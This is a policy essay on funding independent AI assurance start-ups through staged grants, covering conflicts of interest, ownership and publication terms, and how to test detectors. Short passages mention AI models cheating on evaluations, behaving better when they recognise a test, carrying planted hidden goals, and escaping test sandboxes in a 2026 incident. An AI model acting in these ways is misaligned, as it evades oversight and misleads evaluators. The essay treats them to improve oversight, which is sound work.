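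Moody's began charging bond issuers for its ratings in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors paid it, and its ratings rose to Moody's level after it began charging issuers. They rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, which were those with larger expected fees or weaker credit. A general change of method is hard to reconcile with that pattern, though the higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate.

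More recent comparisons give less clear results. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (2025) compares three agencies that charge issuers with one that charges investors, and finds neither model stricter or more accurate overall. Among the agencies that charge issuers, Standard & Poor's was stricter and more accurate than the investor-paid agency, while Fitch was more lenient. Investors also have preferences, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which ratings tended to favour the positions that paying investors held.

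An insurer that paid for AI audits might similarly welcome a harsh report that justified a higher premium. It would still have more reason than the developer to want an accurate one, since it pays when something goes wrong. But changing only who pays is a much smaller reform than Gujarat's, which also stopped plants from choosing their auditors and checked the auditors' work.

### What a staged grant changes

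An SBIR award resembles Gujarat's central pool in one respect, because the money doesn't come from the company under examination. At the standard ceilings, a first and second award total about $2.5 million, which would pay for six to twelve person-years of work at the $200,000 to $400,000 rates assumed earlier. The start-up could use that time to test its detector on models anyone can download, and to publish the results without asking permission. It would then have a tested method and a public record when it first dealt with a large developer, which would put it in a better bargaining position than most young firms.

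The program itself weakens that position, however. A letter from a developer could help the firm advance to the next stage, so the firm has a reason to please developers before it has finished its research. NSF's matching supplements create the same incentive if the matching money comes from a developer. After the second award, the firm needs sales and depends on developers more heavily.

Research funding also leaves the other four parts of independence unchanged. The developer still decides whether to hire the firm, how much the firm can see and what it may publish. The developer can also buy the firm, because SBIR takes no shares in the firms it funds and sets no lasting limit on who may buy them.

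The way a funder measures success could make such a sale more likely. Venture investors get their money back mainly when a company is sold or lists on the stock market. If program managers know their superiors will count venture rounds as successes, they have a reason to choose firms that look easy to sell. A start-up that raised $10 million and then joined OpenAI, as Promptfoo agreed to do, would count as a success even though other developers and the public had lost an independent checker.

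Selling a funded firm to a developer isn't always a loss. A monitoring tool may prevent more harm inside a large developer than as a struggling company's product, and many investors back such firms because they hope for a sale. The loss of independence matters most when a firm sells judgements.

### Terms a funder could attach

A funder can write conditions into the award, but they bind only the firms that accept it. At the Department of Energy, many of the firms that investors liked best chose not to apply for a second award. Strict terms would give strong assurance firms another reason not to apply, leaving the program with applicants that can't get funding elsewhere. The funder has to weigh the loss of those firms against what each condition would achieve.

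A funded firm would publish what share of its income each developer provides and which developers own part of it. AEF-1, an existing standard for AI evaluations, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose founders include METR, RAND and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Brundage works, recommends AEF-1 as a baseline for contracts.

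Disclosure costs little to administer, but it may put off developers that want to keep their testers' names secret, and it shows rivals how the firm is doing. Publishing broad bands, such as "under 15%" or "over half", would tell rivals less. Disclosure also helps only readers who know how to adjust for it. Buyers of bonds with inflated ratings demand a higher return, so professional investors seem able to correct for some of the bias. A hospital choosing between AI products probably can't.

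A funder could bar any developer from owning more than, say, 5% of a funded firm until five years after the firm's last award. This would prevent a developer from gaining influence over the firm that checks it, or from learning its rivals' test results early. The limit might also help the firm win business, since Anthropic would hesitate to open its files to a company that OpenAI partly owned.

A limit on financial ties to developers would shrink the pool of investors. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, for example, and developers understand this technology better than most venture firms do. The firm would also sell for less, because some of the richest bidders couldn't buy it. If the limit covered founders' personal shareholdings, it could exclude former employees of developers, who are some of the best-qualified people to start such a firm. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees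 could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task while someone without shares leads the audit.

Requiring a firm to repay its grants if a developer buys it is a weak deterrent. A company that had received $2.5 million and sold for $180 million, the price F5 agreed to pay for CalypsoAI, would hand back 1.4% of the proceeds, too little to stop the deal. In a $5 million sale, repayment would take half the price, but a firm selling for that amount may have no other way to survive.

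Investors would find a charge of 20% of the sale price harder to ignore. If they saw a one-in-four chance that the eventual buyer would be a developer, the charge would lower the value they expected from a sale by 5%, though some would invest anyway. A developer could also avoid the charge by hiring the firm's staff instead of buying the company, so repayment is better at recovering public money than at keeping a checker independent.

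The funder could protect the firm's right to publish by forbidding it to sign contracts that let a developer block publication of its conclusions. This directly addresses selective publication, but it is the grant condition most likely to lose the firm customers, because a developer can hire a competitor that never took the grant.

A narrower right to publish would lose the firm fewer clients. The firm could insist on stating that the assessment took place, what it covered, what access the developer refused and what the firm concluded, while leaving out secrets. The developer could correct factual errors in the draft and put its objections on record, as Brundage and colleagues propose. They also describe a case in which METR read the full version of a developer's safety document and then said publicly whether the cuts in the published version were reasonable. The firm should lose even fewer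 clients in Illinois, where the audit law will require some publication anyway.

If the start-up had to publish its detector's method, another evaluator could repeat its results, and a developer that later bought the company couldn't take the method away from everyone else.

A firm that publishes its tests can lose its investment in them, and developers can train on the questions. Some test material is also dangerous in itself. The UK AI Security Institute summarises a Canadian proposal for evaluators to be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method but withhold details such as chemical-weapons datasets and successful attacks on a model's safeguards.

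That division suits a grant program. The firm would release the procedure and scoring code but keep the live questions private. It could protect the questions further by planting a distinctive string of characters among them, which would later help show whether a model had trained on the test. The full requirement makes the most sense for methods that venture investors were unlikely to fund anyway, because there is little private investment to lose.

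### Non-profits, governments and licensed firms

Because these terms are hard to write, an obvious objection is that the public could fund non-profits or government institutes, which developers can't buy, instead of trying to protect start-ups from their own investors.

Non-profits have no shareholders waiting for a sale, and those with enough donors don't need to charge developers. Government institutes don't need clients, can work with classified information, and can be large. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, which is six times Britain's whole fund for assurance innovation. Private firms are newer to outside safety evaluation of frontier models. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide do this work full time, mostly at non-profits and government institutes.

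| | Non-profit evaluator | Government institute | Firm a developer hires | Licensed private checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mostly donors | Taxpayers | The developer | The developer |
| Who chooses the checker | Usually the developer | The government, often with the developer's consent | The developer | The developer, from a government list |
| Who owns it | No shareholders | The state | Founders and investors | Investors or a non-profit, within licence rules |
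| Who controls access | Usually the developer | The developer, unless a law says otherwise | The developer, unless a law says otherwise | The licensing law |
| Who decides on publication | Depends on the agreement | The government, within any agreement | Depends on the contract | The licensing law |

Non-profit and state evaluators also face pressure. Donors can have ties to the industry, and non-profits still depend on developers for access. Government policy can change between administrations. A 2023 executive order directed US agencies to write guidelines for testing advanced models, and the next administration rescinded it in January 2025. A state evaluator may also hesitate to embarrass a company that ministers are courting.

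The government institutes don't expect to do everything themselves either. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which links public bodies in nine countries and the European Union, calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of AI.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) makes the fullest case for private checkers. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies that would be checked. They argue that governments are bad at inventing technology. A public agency may struggle to hire top engineers, and those it hires have neither the capital nor the incentive to take risks. Developers invent plenty of safety methods, but they do so to pursue goals that voters haven't approved.

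Under their plan, the government would decide what outcome it wants and license several private regulators that can show they achieve it. Each developer would have to buy one regulator's services. Developers could choose the cheapest or most efficient regulator and switch to another, but no regulator could win business by being lax, because its licence would depend on results. For biological weapons, a panel of experts might license only testers whose work gives high confidence that a model doesn't help amateurs make a toxin. The panel would tighten that standard as knowledge improved.

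The plan gives investors a reason to fund testing methods, which a research grant alone does not. Its weakness is that developers still choose their checker, an arrangement the Gujarat experiment removed. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors could also lose their certificates, yet they misreported 29% of readings. Hadfield and Clark could fairly answer that the old system barely checked auditors' results, whereas their plan depends on such checks. The experiment by Duflo and colleagues can't settle the point because it changed both the choice of auditor and the checking of results.

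Much therefore depends on whether the government can measure the outcome. For self-driving cars, it can count accidents and compare the records of the regulators responsible. Because it can't wait for biological attacks to happen, its experts would have to judge the testers' methods in advance. They would find it as hard as any buyer of assurance does to tell good work from bad.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge the other risks. If only two or three companies build a kind of AI, they can't support competing regulators. Private regulators might also help their clients cheat, and a government might not pay for proper supervision. Hadfield and Clark cite the agencies that gave high ratings to bad securities before the 2008 financial crisis, and the underfunded American oversight of Boeing before two 737 MAX airliners crashed. They reply that supervising five or ten private regulators is easier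 than supervising a thousand companies. That advantage mostly disappears for frontier models, because there are about as many developers as there would be regulators.

Their doubts about the public sector are also stronger as a warning than as a finding, because they offer little direct evidence that state laboratories can't develop tests. Britain's institute has recruited technical staff in numbers few private evaluators can match. The better argument for private firms is that thousands of hospitals, banks and employers may want far more checks than a state institute or a donor could pay for.

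In Gujarat, private auditors did the routine work, and engineering colleges that could not compete with them for clients repeated their measurements. Private firms could likewise do the routine testing of AI, while a government institute or a non-profit reran a random sample of their tests and published how often the results agreed. Developers would have to give that body the same access to their models as the private firms had, either voluntarily or because a law required it.

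## What a staged program for AI assurance could look like and achieve

The US government has used SBIR to pay for new ways of testing AI, but only through individual projects. Detailed plans for a staged grant program reserved for AI assurance firms are hard to find.

### Awards the military has already made

The closest existing example comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military. In September 2026 it opened an SBIR topic for a simulated market in which AI agents trade with one another. DARPA wants to learn whether an agent has hidden biases and whether it cooperates with other agents or deceives them. A funded firm may study an agent only through its inputs and outputs, as many outside testers must.

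Phase I lasts 12 months and Phase II lasts 24, with a fixed payment at each milestone. In month nine, for example, the firm must demonstrate agents built on at least ten language models. By the end of Phase I, the simulated market must have an "allocative efficiency" above 90%, meaning that traders capture more than 90% of the possible gains from trade. If two buyers would pay $10 and $8 for an item, and two sellers would accept $4 and $6, two trades would create a total gain of $8. If only the $10 buyer and the $4 seller trade, the gain is $6, or 75% of the possible total, and the market fails the test.

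That is a clear pass mark, but it only shows that the market works. DARPA also wants software that detects biased agents but doesn't specify what share of them it must catch, so a firm could pass with a realistic market and a poor detector. DARPA expects AI developers to buy the finished product because they face lawsuits over how their systems influence users, but it doesn't mention any developer that has asked for it.

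The Air Force has funded two assurance firms through both programs. CalypsoAI, which tests AI models for weaknesses, received $49,983 in December 2019 and $3.25 million the following August, according to *Secure AI*, an entry in Inknowvation's awards database. Inknowvation's *Improved Accuracy and Speed for GEOINT Missions* lists another $784,842 for testing models that interpret radar images. HiddenLayer skipped the first award and won a $1.25 million contract to adapt its security software for the Air Force, as HiddenLayer (2023) announced. It later won $1.8 million through STTR to work with four academics, according to the University at Buffalo's *UB partnership receives $1.8 million award to accelerate security for AI adoption*.

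These awards total about $7.1 million, 14 times as much as the NIST and NSF awards described earlier. Since then, HiddenLayer has attracted investors and CalypsoAI has found a buyer. But both companies already had products when they won their largest awards, and they might have done just as well without Air Force funding.

### Published proposals

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) called for a task force to research how to conduct and fund third-party audits. More recent proposals differ in what they would fund.

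The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* calls for a coordinated federal research effort. It argues that the market will probably spend too little on experimental research with no immediate commercial use, and notes that much of the expertise is now in universities, start-ups and leading AI companies. This is a good argument for public research money, but universities could do much of the work just as well as start-ups.

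Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into a common fund for independent assessments. The fund would help firms that sell judgements by paying for their assessments. A staged grant would complement it, because firms could use the grant to develop new methods and then sell assessments to the fund.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants the government to run challenges and evaluations, because AI developers work towards whatever benchmarks measure and industry's own benchmarks have gaps. A challenge that pays only the winners would be good value for the public, but a start-up with no savings couldn't afford to compete, whereas a staged grant pays the start-up while it works.

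Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors at several levels, with endorsements for specialties. Accreditors would need tests of whether an auditor is competent, and a grant program could pay to develop those tests.

British programs already have some of the parts a staged assurance program would need. Innovate UK, a public funding agency, runs *AI Champions*, a staged competition for AI products whose second stage allows projects of up to 12 months and £1 million. The agency warns applicants that their chance of success may be about 2%, or one award for every 50 applications. If each application took one employee a month, those 50 would take more than four years of staff time. Winners of Innovate UK's *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets* must publish a benchmark, some of its data, and software that anyone can use to run it. They must also state how others can license the full dataset.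 A staged assurance program could likewise publish its methods while controlling access to its full datasets.

### An invented three-stage program

The program below is hypothetical, and no agency has proposed it. Its first two stages use the same amounts as the hypothetical program in the earlier discussion of gates.

| Stage | Award per firm | Length | Test at the end | Firms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
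| First award | $150,000 | 6 months | Find planted faults at a stated rate, with another team reproducing the result | 100 | $15 million |
| Second award | $1 million | 12 months | Complete a trial on a real system under agreed access | 30 | $30 million |
| Sales stage | Up to $500,000 | 12 months | Win and keep paying customers | 10 | Up to $5 million |

The agency would name problems, such as detecting cheating by AI agents, and let firms choose their methods. It would also pay a separate laboratory to repeat the first-stage tests. If 60 firms claimed to have passed and each repeat cost $40,000, the repeat tests would add $2.4 million, for a total of up to $52.4 million.

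This would be a large program for one field. NSF relaunched its general SBIR and STTR programs in 2026 and expects to spend $210 million a year on awards across nearly all areas of technology, including about 180 SBIR first awards and 80 second awards.

Before its own first test, the start-up that detects when AI models cheat on tests would have to state what it expected to achieve, perhaps catching at least 75% of cheating while wrongly flagging no more than 5% of honest sessions. The laboratory would then prepare 400 new sessions and plant cheating in 100 of them. The software might catch 84 of the 100 and wrongly flag 12 of the 300 honest sessions, or 4%. If a second team that had never worked with the firm then installed the software, ran it on another 400 sessions and got a similar result, the start-up would pass.

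Planting more faults gives a more precise estimate of a detector's true catch rate. If the detector catches 84 of 100, the 95% range for the true rate is about 76% to 90%, and the low end is just above the firm's target. If it catches 21 of 25, the observed rate is also 84%, but the range is 65% to 94%. The smaller test would be cheaper, but it could easily pass a detector that falls well short of its target.

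A good laboratory result can still lead to disappointment in practice, where faults are usually rarer. Let *p* be the share of sessions that involve cheating, *h* the share of cheating the software catches and *f* the share of honest sessions it wrongly flags. The share of its warnings that are correct is:

$$\frac{p\,h}{p\,h+(1-p)\,f}$$

In the laboratory, a quarter of the sessions involved cheating, so 84 of the software's 96 warnings were correct. If only 1% of a customer's sessions involve cheating, the software produces 84 correct warnings and 396 false ones in 10,000 sessions. Fewer than one warning in five is correct, and the customer may soon stop reading them.

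The second award would pay for a trial with a hospital, a bank, a government agency or an AI developer. Before the trial, the host and the start-up would agree in writing how many queries the start-up may make, how long it has, which records it can see and what it may publish. The funding agency should recruit several hosts itself. Otherwise, each start-up would have to ask a developer to host its trial as a favour, which could compromise the start-up's independence before its first sale.

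During the trial, the host's staff would check each warning and record what they changed as a result. The start-up would pass if its tool found real faults the host had missed and gave few enough false warnings for the host to keep using it. A host may be reluctant to admit it missed anything, so an outside reviewer should check a sample of disputed warnings.

To enter the sales stage, a firm would need contracts with at least three unrelated customers, none providing more than half its sales. The program would then add one dollar for every two that customers paid, up to $500,000 on $1 million of sales. This resembles NSF's matching supplements for firms with second awards, except that investors' money wouldn't count toward the match. This stage suits software better than methods that every evaluator ought to be able to copy. The program could count such a method as a success if several independent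 evaluators adopted it, and pay to maintain it.

### Disputed answers and tests that models recognise

To score a test, someone has to know the right answer. The laboratory knows where it planted cheating, but real cases are often ambiguous. A model that finds a helpful file on the test computer may have cheated or may have legitimately used the resources available to it. The results of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol varied greatly depending on how METR counted such behaviour.

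The laboratory could ask three specialists to label each real session without seeing one another's answers. If they agreed on 360 of 400 sessions, it would base the detector's score on those and report the other 40 separately. Leaving out the 40 would make the detector look better than it is, because the hardest cases for people are probably also hard for software.

Planted faults also cover only the problems the tester thought of. To test a method for detecting deception, researchers could train one model to pursue a hidden goal, leave another alone and ask the firm which is which. A method that passes may detect only the effects of that particular training, and it could fail on a model that had become deceptive in some other way. The test would still rule out methods that can't find even the planted goal.

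A model can also undermine a test by recognising it and behaving better than usual. A tool that monitors the model only during tests would then miss some of its bad behaviour. To check for this, the laboratory could compare the model's behaviour on the same tasks presented as an obvious test and as ordinary work. To check whether a model had trained on a benchmark's published questions, the laboratory could compare its score on those questions with its score on new ones of similar difficulty. A model that scored 92% on the published questions and 70% on the new ones had probably trained on the published set.

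The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving warns in *Capability evaluations are not on track* that evaluation results are already difficult to interpret and that tighter security at developers will make outside access harder. Some tests that are possible when a firm applies may therefore be impossible by the time it reaches the trial. To prepare for this, the program could let a firm use a publicly available model if a host withdraws.

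### Methods that go out of date

If the agency decided within a month at each gate, a firm would finish its second award 20 months after applying. Under standard SBIR timing, the same two stages would take three and a half to four years.

Slow reviews are common outside SBIR too. The UK government cites a 2021 survey in which certifying a cybersecurity product under an international scheme took six months to a year on average. It also warns that certification can imply agreement on best practice where none exists, and that it makes methods harder to update. Both problems would be worse in AI testing, where methods are newer.

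DARPA requires the final report to discuss how advances in AI models affect the method, but that report comes after three years of paid work, not counting any wait between the stages. In the hypothetical program, the laboratory would run each test on at least one model released after the firm applied. A method that worked only on older models would fail the test before the program spent another $1 million on it.

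The agency should specify the faults a firm must find but let the firm change how it finds them. For example, if a firm relied on reading models' written reasoning and new models stopped writing it down, the firm could monitor their actions instead. It would tell the agency about the change but would not have to submit a new proposal.

Deciding within a month would be difficult, since many federal agencies already miss longer deadlines. The laboratory's results would help, because reviewers could examine a measured catch rate and a few failures instead of a long business plan. But the people best qualified to review the results may also work for applicants, developers or the laboratory. With so few specialists, the agency might have to decide more slowly to avoid a conflict of interest.

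### Safe operation as a condition of funding

In 2026, a mistake helped AI models escape from tests run with the contractor Irregular and reach outside companies' systems. A start-up with six employees and $150,000 could easily make the same kind of mistake.

DARPA's topic limits the firm's AI agents to a sandbox, a closed computer environment for testing, but none of its milestones requires the firm to prove that the sandbox works. The hypothetical program would require this proof before a firm ran agents capable of attacking or controlling other systems, even during the first award. Firms that only analyse documents or recorded sessions would not need to provide it.

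Another team would set up harmless decoy computers outside the sandbox and give an agent a task that it could complete only by reaching them. The firm would pass if the agent did not reach the decoys, the alarm went off and staff stopped the run within a few minutes. It would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the network, because one wrong setting can make a safe system unsafe.

If an agent escaped during funded work, the firm would have to stop the work, tell the agency and warn any affected company within a day. The agency would pause the award until the firm had fixed the fault. It should cancel the award if the firm hid the escape or acted recklessly, but not every time a firm honestly reported one, because that would give firms a strong reason to hide escapes.

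A shared government sandbox would save each start-up the cost of building one, and specialists could maintain it. But a single fault could affect every firm in the program, much as several developers had problems with tests run by one contractor. Having two or three approved sandboxes would be safer and would probably still cost less than building 100.

Even a careful assurance firm may struggle to pay for an accident. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors have far less capital than developers and could face liability out of proportion to their fees. Auditors might therefore refuse to test the most dangerous systems, where an outside check is most valuable. The program could let firms spend part of an award on insurance, if an insurer would cover them. An insurer's refusal would also be informative, because insurers have their own money at stake.

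### What the first awards might achieve

If each first award increased a firm's chance of raising venture capital by 9 percentage points, as Howell estimates, the hypothetical program's 100 first awards would produce nine additional venture-backed firms for $15 million, or about $1.7 million each.

Plentiful venture capital would weaken the effect. With US venture deals one standard deviation higher, Howell's estimates imply a gain of only 3.7 points, at about $4.1 million per additional firm. Another increase of that size would make the predicted effect negative, which is hard to believe and suggests that the relationship isn't linear in a very large investment boom.

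| Basis for the estimate | Gain, percentage points | Cost of 100 first awards | Additional venture-backed firms | Cost per additional firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | 9 | $15 million | 9 | $1.7 million |
| Department of Energy, plentiful venture capital | 3.7 | $15 million | 3.7 | $4.1 million |
| Air Force open awards, 2024 paper | 12 | $5 million | 12 | $420,000 |
| Air Force open awards, 2021 draft | 5.4 | $5 million | 5.4 | $930,000 |

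All four rows are extrapolations to AI assurance from energy firms or Air Force applicants.

The table also leaves out the later stages. If second awards and sales support added no venture-backed firms, the full $52.4 million would produce nine, at $5.8 million each. In that case, the later stages would make sense only if the agency wanted to learn which methods work on real systems, as well as help firms raise venture funding.

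### How far the SBIR evidence applies

AI assurance firms are mostly young, and few have won an SBIR award, so they might gain more from a grant than the average firm in Howell's data. But they might gain less because many of them write software and investors are already keen on AI.

The Air Force evidence is more relevant to AI assurance in one respect, because applicants to its open competitions were more often software firms. But if a research agency ran the program and didn't buy the products, firms couldn't point investors to a large potential customer, and the cost per additional firm would probably be closer to the Department of Energy's figures.

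There may also be too few good applicants for 100 awards. Britain had fewer than 100 specialised assurance firms in 2024. At the Department of Energy's rate of about six applicants per award, the program would need about 600 applicants. New firms would form to apply, and some existing software companies would enter the field, but the agency would probably have to fund weaker proposals than the ones Howell's estimates are based on.

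A first round of 25 awards would cost $3.75 million and need about 150 applicants at the same award rate. If each award raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital by 9 percentage points, as Howell found, the round would lead to only two or three additional venture-backed firms. The agency could then expand the program if good proposals were going unfunded.

### Better measures of success

Venture funding is a convenient measure of success because investors' databases include firms that never won an award, but it is a poor final measure. A company can raise $50 million by selling a popular security product that misses serious faults, or it can develop an excellent test for deception, give it away and raise nothing.

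Counting activity is also a poor way to measure success. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) describes a four-year contract for Britain's new centre of that name. The published performance targets include at least three research outputs a year and at least three collaborative projects or industry events in total. The centre could meet both of these targets without producing a test that finds any problems.

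An assurance program should count serious faults that outside reviewers confirm and that the host had not already found. It should also report false warnings and the share of firms' results that another team can reproduce. Reviewers should grade each fault's severity without knowing which firm found it, to keep firms from raising their totals by reporting trivial faults.

Changes by developers and hosts are closer to what the public wants. After a year, the agency could ask whether the host had fixed each serious fault, retrained the model, limited its use or done nothing. It should try to confirm the answer by repeating the original test. A host that does nothing may have a good reason. This measure also needs a comparison group, because a host that fixes a fault might have found it anyway.

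The number of faults that firms find can fall because systems have improved or because tests have become worse. The laboratory could tell the two apart by continuing to plant faults of similar difficulty. If firms still catch 84% of the planted faults but find fewer real ones, the systems have probably become safer.

### Comparing winners with losers

If the program worked as well as Howell's estimate suggests, 19 of the 100 winners would later raise venture capital, but ten of them would have done so without the grant. An agency that took credit for all 19 would report a cost of about $790,000 per firm, which is too low because it counts those ten. To estimate the program's effect, the agency has to follow some of the firms it turned down.

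The simplest way to let others measure the grants' effects is to rank all applicants before deciding how many to fund, keep the rankings, and give independent researchers secure access to them. The researchers could then repeat Howell's comparison of firms on either side of the funding cutoff.

A lottery near the cutoff would give stronger evidence. Suppose 300 firms apply for 100 awards. The agency funds the top 70, rejects the bottom 170 and picks 30 of the middle 60 by lottery. The 30 winners and 30 losers would differ only by chance before the award. Reviewers can rarely tell the 90th-best proposal from the 110th, so the lottery would make selection only slightly less accurate.

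One round would include too few firms to detect anything but a huge effect. Suppose 30% of the losers could pass the planted-fault test 18 months later. With 30 winners and 30 losers, the study could reliably detect an effect only if at least about 66% of the winners passed. After five annual rounds, it could detect a rise to about 46%. Detecting an effect on venture funding as large as the one Howell found would take about eight rounds, because far fewer firms raise venture capital.

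The losing firms would have to take the same test, and they would need an incentive to do so. Paying each of the 30 firms $10,000 would cost $300,000 a round, or 2% of the money for first awards. Some firms would have closed or changed their business by then. The researchers should count those firms as lacking a working method rather than leave them out, and should treat closed winners the same way.

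The agency could also use a lottery to check how well its test selects firms for second awards. It might give second awards to the 25 firms with the best test results and choose five more by lottery from the next ten. If the lottery winners did as well in trials as the firms above them, the test would not be separating firms usefully at that level. Five firms a year would provide weak evidence, but after several rounds the agency would have a better idea of whether to relax or replace the test.

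Even when grants are awarded by lottery, comparing winners with losers can mislead in a small field. If a winner hires a loser's best engineer, the award will look more effective than it was. It will look less effective if the loser copies a method the winner published, even though the public benefits from both firms' use of it. The agency could also list ten testing problems of similar importance and choose five at random to fund in the first year. Researchers could then compare progress on all ten, regardless of which firms made it. Ten problems would give only a rough estimate, but it would include the benefits to other firms that a comparison of winners and losers misses.
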